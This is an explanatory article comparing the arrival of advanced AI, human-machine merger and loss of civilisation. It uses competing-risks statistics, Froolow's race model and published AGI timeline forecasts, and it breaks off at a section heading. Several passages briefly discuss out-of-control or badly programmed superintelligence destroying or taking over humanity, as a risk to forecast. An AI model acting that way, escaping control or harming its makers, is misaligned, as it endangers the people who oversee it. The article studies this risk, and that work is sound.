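# Will advanced AI or human-machine merger arrive before civilisation is lost? How to judge which comes first

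## What is being compared, and where does the question come from?

The question is whether advanced AI or human-machine merger will arrive before civilisation is lost. Advanced AI means any artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Merger means joining a human mind to a machine, through either a device in the brain or a computer model of the brain. Loss of civilisation means either human extinction or a collapse after which people never rebuild industrial science. The order matters because a ruined civilisation would not build computers, while a machine more intelligent than its makers could prevent a later disaster or cause one. Mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have discussed the problem since the 1960s, and forecasters have more recently tried to estimate dates for parts of it.

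### Advanced AI

Most public discussion uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the people who use it disagree about what it means. Google DeepMind's version, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the bar at roughly the median human. Because current models already outdo people at many things, the first system to clear that bar would be superhuman at much of what it did. The same paper has a separate term, artificial superintelligence (ASI), for systems with superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. At the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define AGI by work instead: systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of that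 report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

The answer depends partly on how AGI is defined. *Pathways to AGI* cites a claim from Elon Musk's litigation that GPT-4 and two of its successors had achieved a form of AGI. Anyone who accepts a bar that low must conclude that AI came first, some years ago. More evidence about what the machines can do will not settle this dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model had done, but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

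High-level machine intelligence is a stricter and better specified standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) used it in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The standard is met when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and it concerns feasibility, so machines could meet it before any business had adopted them. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047.

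Some of the respondents were asked instead about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date for this was 2116. Occupations are largely made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues noticed the conflict and could not explain it, though they suspected that the wording and order of the questions had some effect. A gap of 69 years between two descriptions of nearly the same thing is a good reason to always quote a date with its definition. Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing.

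Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but the exact threshold varies between authors. *Pathways to AGI* describes what Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls an Economic Turing Test. He considers AI transformative once it passes the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. On the broader definition, transformative AI could come later than high-level machine intelligence if firms and governments were slow to adopt it. It could also come earlier if machines that still failed at many human tasks were good enough at the rest to remake the economy.

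### Merger

"Human-machine merger" can mean two quite different technologies. A brain-computer interface reads from or writes to the nervous system and links it to a computer, but the person remains biological. Whole brain emulation replaces the brain tissue with a computer model of that particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the brain would.

Only an interface that greatly raises a person's mental ability counts as merger, which excludes most medical uses. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge imagined links between computers and people so intimate that the users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He wrote that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick from menus, but such a modest device would fall far short of merger. Tapping the optic nerve might yield about a million bits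 per second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes and knowledge of the fine structure of vision. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be much harder still.

The bar for what counts as a merger also has to be high, or there would be nothing left to forecast. In the same essay, Vinge remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that counted as a merger, it would have happened decades ago.

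"Upload" is an older word for an emulated mind. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes an upload as a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer that emulates the computations of the original neural network, and says a successful transfer would preserve the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. A forecaster can set aside the philosophical claim about consciousness, since the definition of emulation above refers only to behaviour. An upload would also be easier to improve than a brain. Its owner could run it faster, give it more hardware or tidy up its structure, and the improved upload might then work out how to improve itself further. At that point it would look much like advanced AI, but it would still count as merger because it started from a particular human brain.

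### Loss of civilisation

The word "catastrophe" covers disasters with very different consequences for the order of events, and at least four cases need separating.

Extinction is the simplest: no people, so no further technology of human making. Bostrom calls a sudden disaster of this kind a "bang".

In a collapse without recovery, some people survive, but their descendants never get back to industrial science. Bostrom suggests this could happen because the present civilisation has been using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, and a primitive society starting again might not find enough of them to redevelop. Surviving records of past technology could make redevelopment easier, however. He classes this case among the "crunches", which he thought much less probable than "bangs". Crunches also include futures in which civilisation survives but advanced AI or human-machine merger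 never arrives, either because a world government permanently halts progress or because the technology proves too difficult.

A collapse followed by recovery delays the outcome without settling which comes first. In a talk on futures without superhuman intelligence, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described a "Wheel of Time" in which disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation and survivors rebuild it. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long these cycles would be, except that the worst could probably kill everyone.

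A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, often set at a tenth, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. It need not end civilisation. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of the people then alive, yet Vinge found that it made "barely a nick" on a chart of technology against population. The comparison has limits, because fourteenth-century villages did not depend on power grids or container ports, and a modern society might break more easily or recover faster. But a forecast of a global catastrophe is not a forecast of the loss of civilisation, and a global catastrophe will always be at least as probable as the loss of civilisation.

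### Four possible results

To ask which event comes first, one has to choose a date at which to stop looking. With 2100 as the date, there are four possible results:

- AI first: advanced AI arrives by 2100, ahead of merger and ahead of any loss of civilisation.
- Merger first: an ability-raising interface or a whole brain emulation arrives by 2100, ahead of the other two.
- Loss first: civilisation ends by 2100, before either technology exists.
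- None: the year 2100 passes and none of the three has happened.

Exactly one of these four outcomes will occur, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Someone who gives 60% to AI first, 2% to merger first and 8% to loss first (the numbers are invented) implicitly gives 30% to none. People who argue only about AI and doom tend to forget this fourth outcome. Its probability can only shrink as the closing date moves later, so a claim about which event comes first means little without a closing date.

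By a further convention, if a superintelligence destroys its makers, the result counts as AI first, because the machine arrived before the destruction. "AI first" therefore does not mean that civilisation is saved. In 2002 Bostrom ranked ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living. What Vinge called the Singularity, the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human, was his favourite among the non-catastrophic futures, but Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, conceded that it "could be catastrophic" itself.

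Under this rule, only the order of events matters, not their cause. Suppose terrorists used a weaker AI system to design a virus, and the virus ended civilisation before anyone had built advanced AI. That would count as loss first, even though AI contributed to it.

### Hazard, median, tail and conditional probability

Serious discussions of the question use four terms from the study of reliability, which can be explained with an example. In a thousand water pumps, each with an identical bearing, one in ten of the bearings still running fails every year.

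That one in ten is the hazard, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 10%, a tenth of the remaining bearings fail each year, which leaves 900 running after the first year, 810 after the second and 729 after the third. Fewer fail each year, so some are still running after ten years.

The count drops below 500 during the seventh year. This is the median, the time by which half the bearings have failed. It is a poor guide to when any single bearing will fail, since a hundred fail in the first year, while about 120 still work after 20 years and about 40 after 30. These early and late extremes are the tails. They can matter more than the medians in determining which of two events happens first, because an event with a distant median may still come first if the other happens very late.

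Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. A new bearing has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years. A bearing that has already lasted ten has a 35% chance of getting there. Nothing about the metal differs in this simple example; the second figure just makes use of an extra fact. (Real bearings wear, so their hazard rises with age, and the hazard for advanced AI need not stay level either.)

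A forecast can also rest on conditions that are easy to miss. A manufacturer may quote a median life of seven years for a pump, assuming the pump room never floods. That figure is sound, but an owner on a flood plain cannot use it alone to work out whether the pump will be running in seven years. The survey's 2047 date is also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes most of the disasters that could come before advanced AI. The same answers also give a 10% chance by 2027, two decades before the median.

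Large impacts from space are at the other end of the scale. Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. That is a chance of 0.0002% a year, or roughly one in 6,800 between 2026 and 2100. The chance of extinction is lower still, because he thinks it would probably take an object three to ten kilometres across.

### How the question arose

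The idea that humanity might be in a race goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good (1966). His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The word "early" implies that something else threatens human survival and could come first.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He added the condition, which Vinge quotes, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

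Later readers tend to quote Good on the intelligence explosion and leave out the rest. According to a Gizmodo article, people almost always omit the opening sentence when they quote the paper, and a page of Good's sayings at organism.earth ends the famous line just before the proviso. These omissions matter because the missing parts contain both sides of the later argument, the danger of waiting and the danger of the machine. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

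Good had written about one kind of machine. In 1993 Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear: in computers, in large networks together with their users, through close interfaces between computers and people, and through biological improvement of the human brain. The third is now called merger by interface. The fourth involves no machine in the mind, so it falls outside this comparison. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. This amounts to predicting that merger would come first. He was less sure that it would be safer. He reported a reviewer's worry that enhanced individuals would form a "sinister elite", and acknowledged that a being built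 from scratch might be kinder than one descended from predators.

Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Asked in 2010 whether things were on schedule, he kept those dates and called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future (Vinge, 2010). He was ranking the Singularity above every other future in which civilisation survives, but he did not estimate there how likely civilisation is to be lost.

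Bostrom's 2002 paper focused on the disasters themselves. He defined an existential risk as the risk of a disaster that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Besides bangs (sudden extinction) and crunches (human life continues but its potential is permanently thwarted), he included futures in which an advanced successor civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible, or slowly loses what people value. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. That figure cannot be used as the chance that civilisation is lost before advanced AI or human-machine merger arrives, because it has no end date and includes disasters that superintelligence would cause.

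Bostrom also argued that people can partly choose the order in which technologies arrive. He thought that banning a lucrative technology everywhere is probably impossible, but that governments and funders can slow some lines of work and speed up others, so that defences arrive before the weapons they are meant to stop. He called this differential technological development. He wanted superintelligence, among other technologies, to arrive early because he thought it would reduce other risks.

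By 2019, arguments about what to do explicitly depended on which would come first. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) set out rival priorities for someone who values all future welfare equally, including preventing extinction and preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilisation. Speeding up technological breakthroughs could take priority if people can achieve them before catastrophe occurs. They did not claim to know whether people can, and they criticised earlier writers for generally taking sides without careful empirical study of the possible futures.

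## How do you work out the chance that one event comes before another?

Baum and colleagues left open whether technological breakthroughs can come before a catastrophe. Medical statisticians have studied problems of this form for decades. A man with prostate cancer may die of a heart attack first, and then nobody can find out when the cancer would have killed him. Statisticians call such events competing risks. The first to happen prevents or changes the others, so it is the only one people can observe. Advanced AI and loss of civilisation are related in the same way, so the medical methods apply to them too. The main difference is that doctors can study thousands of patients, but there is only one civilisation.

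### The basic calculation

Suppose advanced AI is certain to arrive within three years, with a 50% chance of arriving at the end of the first year, 30% at the end of the second and 20% at the end of the third. Suppose also that civilisation has a 10% chance of ending in each year it reaches. (That figure is far too high, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.)

For AI to come first in year one, it must arrive then (50%) and civilisation must survive the year (90%), which gives 45%. For year two the chance is 30% times 81%, or 24.3%, and for year three it is 20% times 72.9%, or 14.6%. These add up to 83.9%, and the remaining 16.1% is the chance that loss comes first.

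The general formula does the same with very thin slices of time. For any two independent events A and C,

P(A before C) = ∫ f(t) × S(t) dt, taken over all times t from zero onwards.

Here f(t) is the density of A, meaning its probability per unit of time around time t, and S(t) is the chance that C has not happened by then. Multiplying the two is valid only if the events are independent, so that learning when AI would arrive gives no information about when civilisation would end. That is a strong assumption, and dropping it can change the answer a lot.

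The formula becomes very simple when both hazards are constant. If A has hazard a and C has hazard c, then f(t) is a × exp(−at) and S(t) is exp(−ct). Their product is a × exp(−(a + c)t), and the integral comes to

P(A before C) = a / (a + c).

This makes sense without the calculus, because in any short interval the chances of A and C are in the ratio a to c. When one of them happens, the odds that it was A are therefore also a to c. Sigman (2016) gives the example of two computer monitors in lecture notes on the exponential distribution, which is the pattern of waiting times that a constant hazard produces. The office monitor has a hazard of 0.25 a year and the home monitor 0.5, so the office monitor has a one-in-three chance of breaking first. The average wait for the first breakage is 1 / 0.75 years, or 16 months, whichever monitor breaks first.

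### Why the mean matters more than the median

A constant hazard is a reasonable starting point for asteroid strikes, which do not become more likely because a long time has passed since the last one. A constant hazard suits AI less well, since researchers build on earlier work. The calculation requires a constant hazard only for the loss of civilisation, so the wait for AI can follow any pattern.

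Let T be the wait for advanced AI in years, and let c be the background risk, the continuing yearly risk of losing civilisation from causes other than advanced AI. If T were known exactly, civilisation would survive that long with probability exp(−cT). Since T is uncertain, one takes the average of exp(−cT) over all its possible values, giving each value its own probability. Mathematicians write that average as E[exp(−cT)], so

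P(loss first) = 1 − E[exp(−cT)].

*Laplace Transforms of Improper Random Variables* (Prabhu and Hlynka, 2021) proves this relation for any random wait and an independent "catastrophe" that occurs at a constant rate. The average is known as a Laplace transform. If the background risk changes over the years, the total hazard accumulated by the time AI arrives replaces the product cT.

When cT is small, 1 − exp(−cT) is almost equal to cT, so the chance that loss comes first is roughly the yearly hazard multiplied by the mean wait. In the three-year example, the mean wait is 1.7 years and the hazard is 10%, which gives 17%, close to the exact 16.1%. This estimate is always too high, and the error grows as the hazard or the wait increases.

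Forecasters usually report the median, which can mislead here. The table below compares three distributions of the waiting time for AI, all with a median of 12 years, against a background risk of 0.2% a year. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Wait for advanced AI | Median wait | Mean wait | Hazard × mean | Exact chance of loss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 years | 12 years | 12 years | 2.4% | 2.4% |
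| Constant hazard | 12 years | 17.3 years | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 6, 12 or 60 years, equally likely | 12 years | 26 years | 5.2% | 5.0% |

The chance that civilisation is lost first doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although the median date for AI is the same in every row. The difference comes from long waits, because civilisation faces the background risk every year until AI arrives. Two people who agree on the median date and the yearly risk could therefore still differ by a factor of two on the chance that loss comes first.

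### What happens if AI may not come this century

Many people think AI will probably come soon but might not come at all this century. We can represent this view by taking the constant-hazard case from the table and moving one-fifth of the probability to "no AI before 2100". The other four-fifths keep the same distribution, with a median of 12 years. The period from 2026 to 2100 is 74 years.

If AI does not arrive before 2100, civilisation faces the full 74 years of background risk, and the chance of losing it in that time is 13.8%. This case has a one-fifth probability, so it contributes about 2.8 percentage points to the overall chance. In the other four-fifths, the chance that civilisation is lost by 2100, before AI arrives, is 3.3%, which contributes about 2.6 points. The total is about 5.4%, and about half of it comes from the one-fifth chance that AI does not arrive before 2100.

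Counting years of exposure gives the same result. On average, civilisation is exposed for about 28 years before AI arrives or the year 2100 is reached, whichever is sooner. About 15 of those years come from the late fifth, yet the overall median has moved only from 12 years to 17. To estimate the chance that loss comes first, a forecaster should therefore spend at least as much effort on the probability that AI is very late as on the median date.

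Moving the fifth to "AI never" and removing the closing date raises the total chance of loss first to about 23%, because a constant hazard strikes eventually and so the whole fifth is added to it. The hazard-times-mean rule fails here because, as Prabhu and Hlynka point out, a wait that might last for ever has an infinite mean. In their example, four customers join a queue for every three served. The queue has a one-in-four chance of never emptying, so it has no finite average time to empty. A closing date avoids this problem because each wait is then counted only up to that date.

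### Adding merger

With constant hazards, a third event is easy to include. For any number of independent events, each event's chance of coming first is its own hazard divided by the sum of all the hazards. *Exponential Distributions*, a chapter of online course notes, calls this rule an "exponential race".

Suppose merger has a hazard of 0.5% a year, again an invented figure. The hazard for AI with a 12-year median is about 5.8% a year and the background risk is 0.2%, so the total is about 6.5%. With no closing date, AI would come first 89% of the time, merger 8% and loss 3%. Stopping the clock at 2100 brings in the fourth result, that none of the three has happened. The next table gives the four probabilities with and without merger, and with and without the late fifth. (Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

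| Assumptions | AI first | Merger first | Loss first | None by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and loss only | 95.5% | – | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| AI and loss, one-fifth on no AI before 2100 | 76.4% | – | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Merger added | 88.5% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Merger added, one-fifth on no AI before 2100 | 70.8% | 11.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |

Adding merger to the calculation lowers the chance that loss comes first, because some disasters now come after merger, but civilisation is no safer in any given year. Merger is much more likely to come first when AI is late. It does so in 29% of the cases with no AI before 2100, which make up a fifth of the total, and in 8% of the rest.

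A collapse from which people recover does not fit this scheme, because it sets them back without ending the race. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, study tasks of this sort, in which a disaster at any step destroys all progress and the work starts again. If q is the chance of disaster at each step and p is the chance that a single attempt finishes without one, the expected number of steps to completion is (1 − p) / (qp).

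Suppose a society needs 250 undisturbed years to get from early industry to advanced AI. With a 0.2% yearly chance of a full reset, each attempt has a 61% chance of success and the expected time to reach advanced AI is about 325 years. If the yearly chance is 1%, only 8% of attempts succeed and the expected time is over 1,100 years. In this model, survivors start again at once, with the same resources and none of their predecessors' knowledge. Assuming an immediate restart makes recovery look too quick, while assuming that all knowledge is lost makes it look too slow.

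### The chance if nothing intervenes, and the actual chance

The 2047 date from Grace and colleagues' survey is conditional on science continuing undisturbed. The chance that AI exists by then is lower than the survey's forecast, because something might disrupt science first.

Medicine has the same distinction. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, separate a patient's actual risk of dying from a disease by a given date from the risk in a "virtual world" where nothing else could kill the patient. With constant hazards a for the disease and c for everything else, the actual risk by time t is

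a / (a + c) × (1 − exp(−(a + c)t)),

whereas the risk in the virtual world is 1 − exp(−at). Now let a be the hazard for AI and c the background risk. With a 12-year median and a background risk of 0.2%, the chance of AI by 2100 is 98.6% if nothing intervenes and 95.5% in fact, a fairly small difference. If the background risk were 2% a year, the actual chance would be only 74%, and the undisturbed forecast would still be 98.6%.

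People confuse the two quantities even in medical research. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 clinical studies in leading journals, all of patients subject to competing risks, and found problems in 35. In 24 of those, the researchers had used a standard survival curve that treats patients who die of something else as if they had left the study, which overstates the actual risk of the disease. Someone who reads a conditional date for AI as a plain prediction makes the same mistake. The opposite mistake is to lower a forecast to account for wars and pandemics when the forecaster has already allowed for them, which counts the danger twice.

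The same paper describes an imaginary drug trial that helps to explain what a delay to AI would do to the order of events. Untreated patients die of the disease at a hazard of 1 and of other causes at a hazard of 0.5, so a third of them eventually die of other causes. A treatment that halves the first hazard, and does nothing at all to the second, raises that share to a half. The treatment has not made the other causes more dangerous; patients simply live long enough to meet them. Similarly, halving the yearly hazard for AI lengthens its median wait from 12 years to 24 and raises the chance of loss first from 3.3% to 6.5%, with the background risk unchanged. (This calculation ignores any danger from AI itself.)

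The virtual world also depends on how the rival event is removed. Koller and colleagues discuss the example of abolishing deaths from lung cancer. A new chemotherapy would not change deaths from heart disease, but a campaign that stopped people smoking would reduce those too, so the two versions of a world without lung cancer deaths would have different survival curves. "If there is no catastrophe" is vague in the same way. Civilisation might avoid catastrophe by luck, or because governments had agreed to tight controls on dangerous technology. Such controls could slow AI as well, so forecasters with different versions in mind should not expect to agree.

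### When the two times share a cause

Everything so far has assumed independence. Statistics on which event came first, and when, cannot show whether the assumption is true.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, gave the standard proof. He considered an animal exposed to several possible causes of death and gave each cause a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only danger. An experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis proved that however the causes are connected, a model with fully independent causes can produce exactly the same results. So if an independent model fits the data well, that is no evidence that the causes are independent.

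His worked example shows how large the error can be. He took two causes of death and linked their times by a known formula. Under this formula, an animal facing only the first cause has a 37% chance of reaching age ten (in arbitrary units). An analyst who has perfect data on first deaths but wrongly assumes the two times are independent would calculate a chance of about 0.25%. If the link were one-fifth as strong, the analyst would get 14%, well under half the true figure.

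Even perfect separate forecasts of the two events would not determine the chance that one comes before the other. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2013), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, note that knowing the full distribution of each time does not determine their joint distribution. Suppose AI is equally likely to be due in 10 years or in 40, and civilisation has a 10% chance of a fatal disaster due in year 20 and no other risk. Under these forecasts, the chance that civilisation is lost first depends on how the two times are related. It is 10% if the disaster is due only in cases where AI is due in 40 years, 5% if the two are unrelated, and zero if the disaster is due only in cases where AI is due in 10 years.

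Statisticians have ways round the problem, but they need extra assumptions. Schwarz and colleagues found that the link can often be recovered if one already knows which family of formulas it belongs to. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) says that without any assumptions the range of possible answers is too wide to be informative, and that assumptions strong enough to narrow it cannot be tested. The claim about testing seems too sweeping. In *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, Akhmedov (2026) shows that data can sometimes contradict a set of assumptions, given one factor that affects the timing of only one event and another that affects the timing of only the other. Even then, a contradiction does not show which assumption was wrong. The method also compares groups of cases in which the factors differ,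 and nobody has groups of civilisations to compare. Neither advanced AI nor the loss of civilisation has happened yet, so there are no data on which comes first, and any view about the link has to come from an argument about causes.

Events in other fields often share causes. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) gives the example of diseases that share molecular pathways, whose times of onset will be strongly correlated. Rivalry between great powers could similarly speed up AI research and make war more likely. A long economic and political decline could instead slow research while also making war more likely.

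For example, suppose the median wait for AI is equally likely to be 6 or 24 years, and the background risk is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.35% a year. The background risk still averages 0.2% a year.

- If the two are unrelated, the chance of loss first is 4.0%.
- If a shared cause such as rivalry pairs fast AI with high risk, the chance falls to 2.3%, because the dangerous period is short.
- If a shared cause such as decline pairs slow AI with high risk, the chance rises to 5.6%.

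The hazard-times-mean rule explains the pattern. The answer depends on the average of the product of hazard and wait, which differs from the product of their averages when the two are correlated. In this example, a shared cause can raise or lower the answer by about 40%, depending on whether it moves the hazard and the wait in the same direction or in opposite directions, without changing either forecast taken alone. People who combine one expert's date for AI with another expert's yearly risk are assuming, usually without saying so, that no such cause exists.

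### Froolow's race

Estimates of AI risk often leave out time. Froolow, who has taught model-building in health economics, made this criticism of a well-known 2021 model by Joseph Carlsmith, in an essay for a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The model breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities together. Froolow compared this to watching a single hurdler and asking whether he finishes. In reality, several threats could end humanity, and once one of them has, the others cannot.

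Froolow's alternative, the "Race to the End of Humanity", is a race between three events. One, which follows Carlsmith's steps, is a catastrophe caused by AI that is out of human control. Another is a good outcome, in which researchers solve alignment (making AI do what people want) so completely that the danger disappears. The third is an unrelated catastrophe, which covers extinction from other causes, a permanent totalitarian regime, and people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate everyone else.

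In 2022 Froolow surveyed people concerned with AI risk, and most of the model's inputs came from their answers. The respondents put the chance of an out-of-control catastrophe at 9.7%, given that AI is invented. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. On the medians alone, the solution comes a few years too late, but about 20% of the responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe. To account for these responses, the model drew dates at random from the answers thousands of times and counted how often each event came first. It kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the timing.

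Including the order of events lowered the model's estimated chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, a fall of about a third. Some of that probability shifted to other disasters, so the overall risk of disaster fell by less than 3.1 percentage points. Froolow also found that moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the out-of-control risk, because it left more time to solve alignment.

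Froolow acknowledged several weaknesses in the model. It treats alignment as a single step that either has or has not happened, and it assumes that researchers are limited by time, when the limit might be money or expertise. It does not allow for governments changing their funding or policies as the danger becomes clearer. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and Froolow took a missing date for alignment to mean that the respondent thought alignment was impossible. Froolow also claimed no expertise in AI risk, found the model inelegant, and did not consider it better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

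Adding a competing event that removes the danger can only lower the chance of catastrophe, just as adding merger lowered the chance that loss comes first, so the model was bound to produce a lower figure. The size of the drop to 6.7% is less certain, because respondents who put the risk at 9.7% may already have allowed for the chance that alignment is solved in time. If so, the model counts that chance twice. Froolow tried to prevent this by separating alignment that needs no special effort from alignment that takes years of work, but survey respondents may not have made that distinction.

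The model also does not estimate whether AI or the loss of civilisation comes first. It assumes that someone invents AI before 2070 and counts extinction from other causes only from that point, so it leaves out most cases in which civilisation ends before AI exists.

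## When is advanced AI expected, and what do the forecasts assume?

The examples so far used an invented median wait of 12 years for advanced AI. Published forecasts give median dates from 2027 to 2116, but these dates refer to different events, and several are conditional on other assumptions.

The forecasts with the earliest arrival dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. It published a new forecast on 10 November 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher", able to do every part of AI research, will probably arrive during 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before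 2028.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has one question on a "weakly general" AI and another on the first general AI. Nearly 2,000 people have answered each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a smaller, more select panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), whom the institute is surveying over three years alongside members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's most recent forecast dates.

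The October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported by Grace and colleagues, is older than the expert panel but much larger. This section also covers Toby Ord and Scott Alexander because both explain their reasoning at length. Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, gave his dates to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026. Alexander gives his in *My AI Opinions*, an undated post on Astral Codex Ten.

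| Who and when | Event defined | Condition assumed | Median | Probability left for late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | Under half after 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Apparently the same | Varies by forecaster | 35–65% for 2028 onwards, or never |
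| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test, two exams and a video game | None stated | September 2027 | About 25% after November 2029 |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | First general AI: harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, plus assembling a model car | None stated | November 2030 | About 25% after October 2036 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, undated | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 2034 | 25% after 2045 |
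| Ord, interviewed by Wiblin, July 2026 | Transformative AI: able to take over the world, and at least doubling the pace of science | None stated | 2038 | 50% after 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Science continues without major disruption | 2047 | 50% after 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | The same | 2116 | 50% after 2116 |
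| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI that beats a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 (for the median only) | 2050 | 20% not before 2100 |

Several of these events are not advanced AI in the sense used here. A superhuman AI researcher could still be poor at law or management, though its makers might soon use it to build something broader. Metaculus's "weakly general" system could fall far short. Ord's standard is higher than necessary, because a machine could match people at most mental work without being able to take over the world. The closest fits are AI that automates white-collar work, the expert panel's definition and high-level machine intelligence. Forecasts for these three still differ by two decades or more.

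Another option is to define the event by a test against people. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) chose the moment when somebody develops a system that can pass, under hostile questioning, for a human in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. This test would be hard to pass by fluent conversation alone, but it does not require the system to be cheap or widely available.

### What the conditions leave out

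The survey's 2047 date applies only if science continues without major disruption. The survey can supply the distribution for AI in the formula, but it cannot show by itself whether AI will come before a disaster.

The AI Futures Project's forecast allows for wars and pandemics but assumes that companies and governments will not decide to hold AI back. For a date only a year away, a natural disaster is unlikely to make much difference, but a deliberate slowdown could. The forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope somebody will change the course they describe. If they succeed, AI will come later, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

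Other forecasters ask when AI would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. This assumption excludes even more possible delays, including those from ordinary regulation and shortages of money.

The condition "given arrival before 2100" is the easiest to misread. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, so the unconditional median must be later. This calculation is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The superforecasters' median of 2047 also assumes arrival before 2100.

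The remaining 20% covers cases with very different implications for this question. Civilisation may have ended, governments may have banned the technology, or the problem may have proved too hard. The figure does not show how the experts divided the 20% among these cases.

Metaculus attaches no condition to its dates, so in principle its forecasters should allow for the chance that a catastrophe comes first. But nobody would then be left to settle the question or award points, so forecasters who care about their scores have little reason to allow for it. It seems safer to read these dates as partly conditional on survival.

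Forecasts also differ over whether AI has to be in use. The definition of high-level machine intelligence requires only that the machines be feasible. Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and 50% that it is under ten. He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became useful for them. AI has spread faster so far and could do some of the installation and training itself, but regulation might delay it.

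The earlier date is the right one for deciding which event comes first, because the machine exists by then. The later date matters more to someone who hopes that AI will prevent a pandemic or a war, because AI can't do that until people put it to use.

### Why some people expect it within a few years

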